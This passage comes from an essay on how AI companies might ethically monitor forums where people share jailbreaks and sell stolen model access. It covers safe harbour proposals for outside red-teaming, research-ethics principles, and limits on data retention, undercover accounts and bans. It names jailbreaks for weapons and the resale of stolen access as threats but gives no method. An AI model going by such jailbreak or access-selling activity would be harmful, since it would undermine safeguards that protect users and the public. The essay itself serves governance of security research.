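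Silent observation avoids most of this risk, so it should be the normal rule, even though the company will lose access to groups that expect contributions. That loss is acceptable for groups that discuss spam or explicit fiction, but it may be too great if there is specific evidence that a group is sharing a jailbreak for biological weapons.

### Critics and rivals

A company that reads forums to find attackers will also find people who dislike it, and its security staff can abuse that knowledge. In 2019, members of eBay's security team harassed a couple whose newsletter criticised the company, sending them live insects and a bloody pig mask. eBay later agreed to pay a $3 million criminal penalty.

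No public evidence shows that an AI company has used forum monitoring against a critic, but AI companies have used other powers against people who tested their products. According to Longpre and colleagues, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking. A company may sincerely believe such an allegation because a hostile test and an attack can look alike, which is a good reason for somebody else to judge whether it is true.

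This Week in Security describes a survey of more than a hundred security researchers and journalists, most of whom had received a threat over their work. The project's page, *Under Pressure* (2026), lists takedown notices and defamation suits among the methods people use to stifle critical reporting. The sample was small, and people who had been threatened had more reason to respond.

It is harder to decide what monitoring is acceptable when the targets are rivals, because a company sometimes has good reason to investigate them. Anthropic used the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff to trace illicit distillation. But the same investigation could also reveal what a competitor is building or who its customers are. The company can reduce the temptation to misuse this information by keeping it from staff who set prices, design products or handle the press.

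### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues wanted AI companies to make two commitments to outside testers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people for good-faith research that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and under a technical one, it wouldn't suspend their accounts. To make this work, it could let universities or non-profits approve researchers, or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Anyone could claim protection, but they would have to justify their conduct afterwards, so a criminal couldn't escape just by claiming to be a researcher.

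The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" objected to companies being the only judges of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, which still found the scope of that protection ambiguous.

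More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor for AI researchers, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then presented the idea to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office clarified that common ways of testing AI don't violate the federal ban on breaking digital locks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Librarian of Congress refused a formal exemption, partly for lack of evidence that the ban significantly deterred researchers, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. That decision is a reason to be cautious about claims that researchers are being silenced, though it concerned only one law.

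The most practical result so far came in January 2026, when the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers have to adopt the safe harbour separately.

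Leading AI companies still keep tight control over outside testing, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network and decides who gets work, which can be as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports public disclosure but asks researchers to coordinate the timing with it. Because an early post could give attackers a working jailbreak, this request is reasonable if the company answers quickly.

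These protections apply to testing a model. They don't limit what a company may record about someone who merely discusses jailbreaks on a forum, so a company that monitors forums needs further rules.

### Standards from research ethics

*The Menlo Report* (2012) sets out four principles for research involving computers and networks. Three come from a 1979 report on medical and behavioural research: respect for persons, beneficence (doing more good than harm) and justice. The fourth is respect for law and public interest.

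*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) shows how researchers applied ethical principles to a forum database that someone had leaked about ten years earlier. Out of respect for persons, they removed as much identifying information as they could. They judged the risk of harm small because the leak was old and they didn't name its source. They treated all threads equally in the interest of justice, and explained their methods in the public interest.

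For an AI company, respect for persons would mean keeping few names and taking extra care with minors. Beneficence would mean collecting only what someone can use to prevent harm. Justice, which is easy to overlook, would mean not putting most of the burden of monitoring on the people who pose the least risk. A company that watches whatever is convenient will do this, because open hobbyist servers are much easier to read than closed criminal ones. Respect for the public interest would mean admitting that the monitoring exists.

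Academic standards are only a starting point for AI companies, because researchers usually promise that their work will not harm any individual, while a company may read a post and then ban its author. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on a darknet forum, collected no private messages and planned to share only aggregate findings with the police. University researchers also need approval from an ethics committee, but a company's own managers can approve its monitoring. A company should therefore let people appeal bans and accept outside review of its monitoring.

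### Three policies for one server

Suppose a chat server has 5,000 members, and 20 of them sell stolen access to a company's model. The others swap jailbreaks, test models, write stories or just read.

If the company collected everything, its analysts could trace each seller's history, see who vouched for whom, and search old messages whenever a new jailbreak appeared. But they would also hold records on 4,980 people who sell nothing, or 249 for every seller. Software with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would find 18 of the 20 sellers and wrongly flag about 50 other members. The archive would also be dangerous if it leaked. Tiidenberg, in *Ethics in Digital Research*, recalls a student who published data on 70,000 users of a dating site and claimed to be helping other researchers.

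A second policy is to keep only attack content, such as jailbreak text, prices and exposed keys, and discard usernames. Engineers can revoke a key without knowing who stole it and retrain a classifier guard without knowing who wrote the jailbreak. But analysts couldn't tell whether 20 advertisements came from 20 sellers or one, and the company couldn't build a court case like Microsoft's. The company could recover some of this information by replacing each username with a random code for a few months. Removing usernames doesn't guarantee anonymity, because anyone can search for a jailbreak's exact wording and find its author. Academics solve this by paraphrasing, but testers need the original text, so the company should let only a few people see it.

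Finally, the company could join the server under its own name and offer members a bug bounty. OpenAI already invites hackers acting in good faith to report flaws, so this would extend an existing practice to the server. Members would know who was reading, and researchers could earn money for work they had been giving away. Some members might also report the sellers. The sellers would have no reason to cooperate and might move to a private group. The company would also have to pay rewards and sort through poor reports.

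| Policy | Members on record | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect everything | 5,000 | Full history of each seller | Files on 4,980 others, and great harm if they leak |
| Keep attack content without names | None by name | Keys to revoke and jailbreaks to test | Hard to link posts or identify sellers |
| Engage openly through a bounty | Those who choose to take part | Willing help from honest members | Sellers stay silent or leave |

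The second and third policies work well on this server because they deal with different people. The bounty brings in jailbreaks from honest members, and collection without names finds the stolen keys. An open announcement may drive the sellers away, so the company might revoke the keys first. If it needs to identify a seller for a lawsuit or the police, it can open a file on that person, which means at most 20 files instead of 5,000. Collecting everything is easier to defend on a marketplace that exists only to sell stolen access, because few members there are bystanders.

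### Workable limits

The company should begin by writing down a purpose narrow enough to rule out some kinds of monitoring, such as "finding universal jailbreaks for weapons and stolen access to our models." "Protecting the company's reputation" is too broad because it would let analysts watch critics.

The purpose of the monitoring determines what data to keep. Analysts might delete posts within a week if they contain no attack, and remove a seller's username after six months, unless an investigation is still open. Automatic deletion matters more than the exact periods, because busy analysts rarely go back to clear old files.

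The same rules must also apply to any intelligence firm the company hires. Otherwise the company could receive a report without names while the firm stored all 5,000 members' messages and sold access to other clients. Some firms collect for many customers and won't delete posts at one customer's request, but the company can still refuse to receive names or to pay for profiles of people who aren't selling anything.

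An undercover account should require written approval from someone outside the monitoring team, evidence of serious harm in the specific group it would join, and an end date. Analysts shouldn't ask for new attacks, share working ones or befriend members for information. If most of a group's members turn out to be children, the analyst should leave and pass any evidence of danger to people trained to deal with it.

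A forum post alone shouldn't be enough for a ban. Investigators should find evidence in the company's own logs, tell the user roughly what rule they broke, and let someone who wasn't involved hear an appeal. In an emergency, such as apparent work on a biological weapon, they could suspend the account first and hold the review afterwards.

An outside auditor could check whether the company follows these rules by reading a random sample of its records. If 5% of the records broke the rules, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 1% did, the same sample would miss them all 37% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 records to cut that risk to 5%. Random sampling is likely to miss a single file on a journalist, so the auditor should also search for the names of known critics and rivals' employees. The company could then publish the number of named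 files, undercover accounts and successful appeals each year without revealing which groups it watches.
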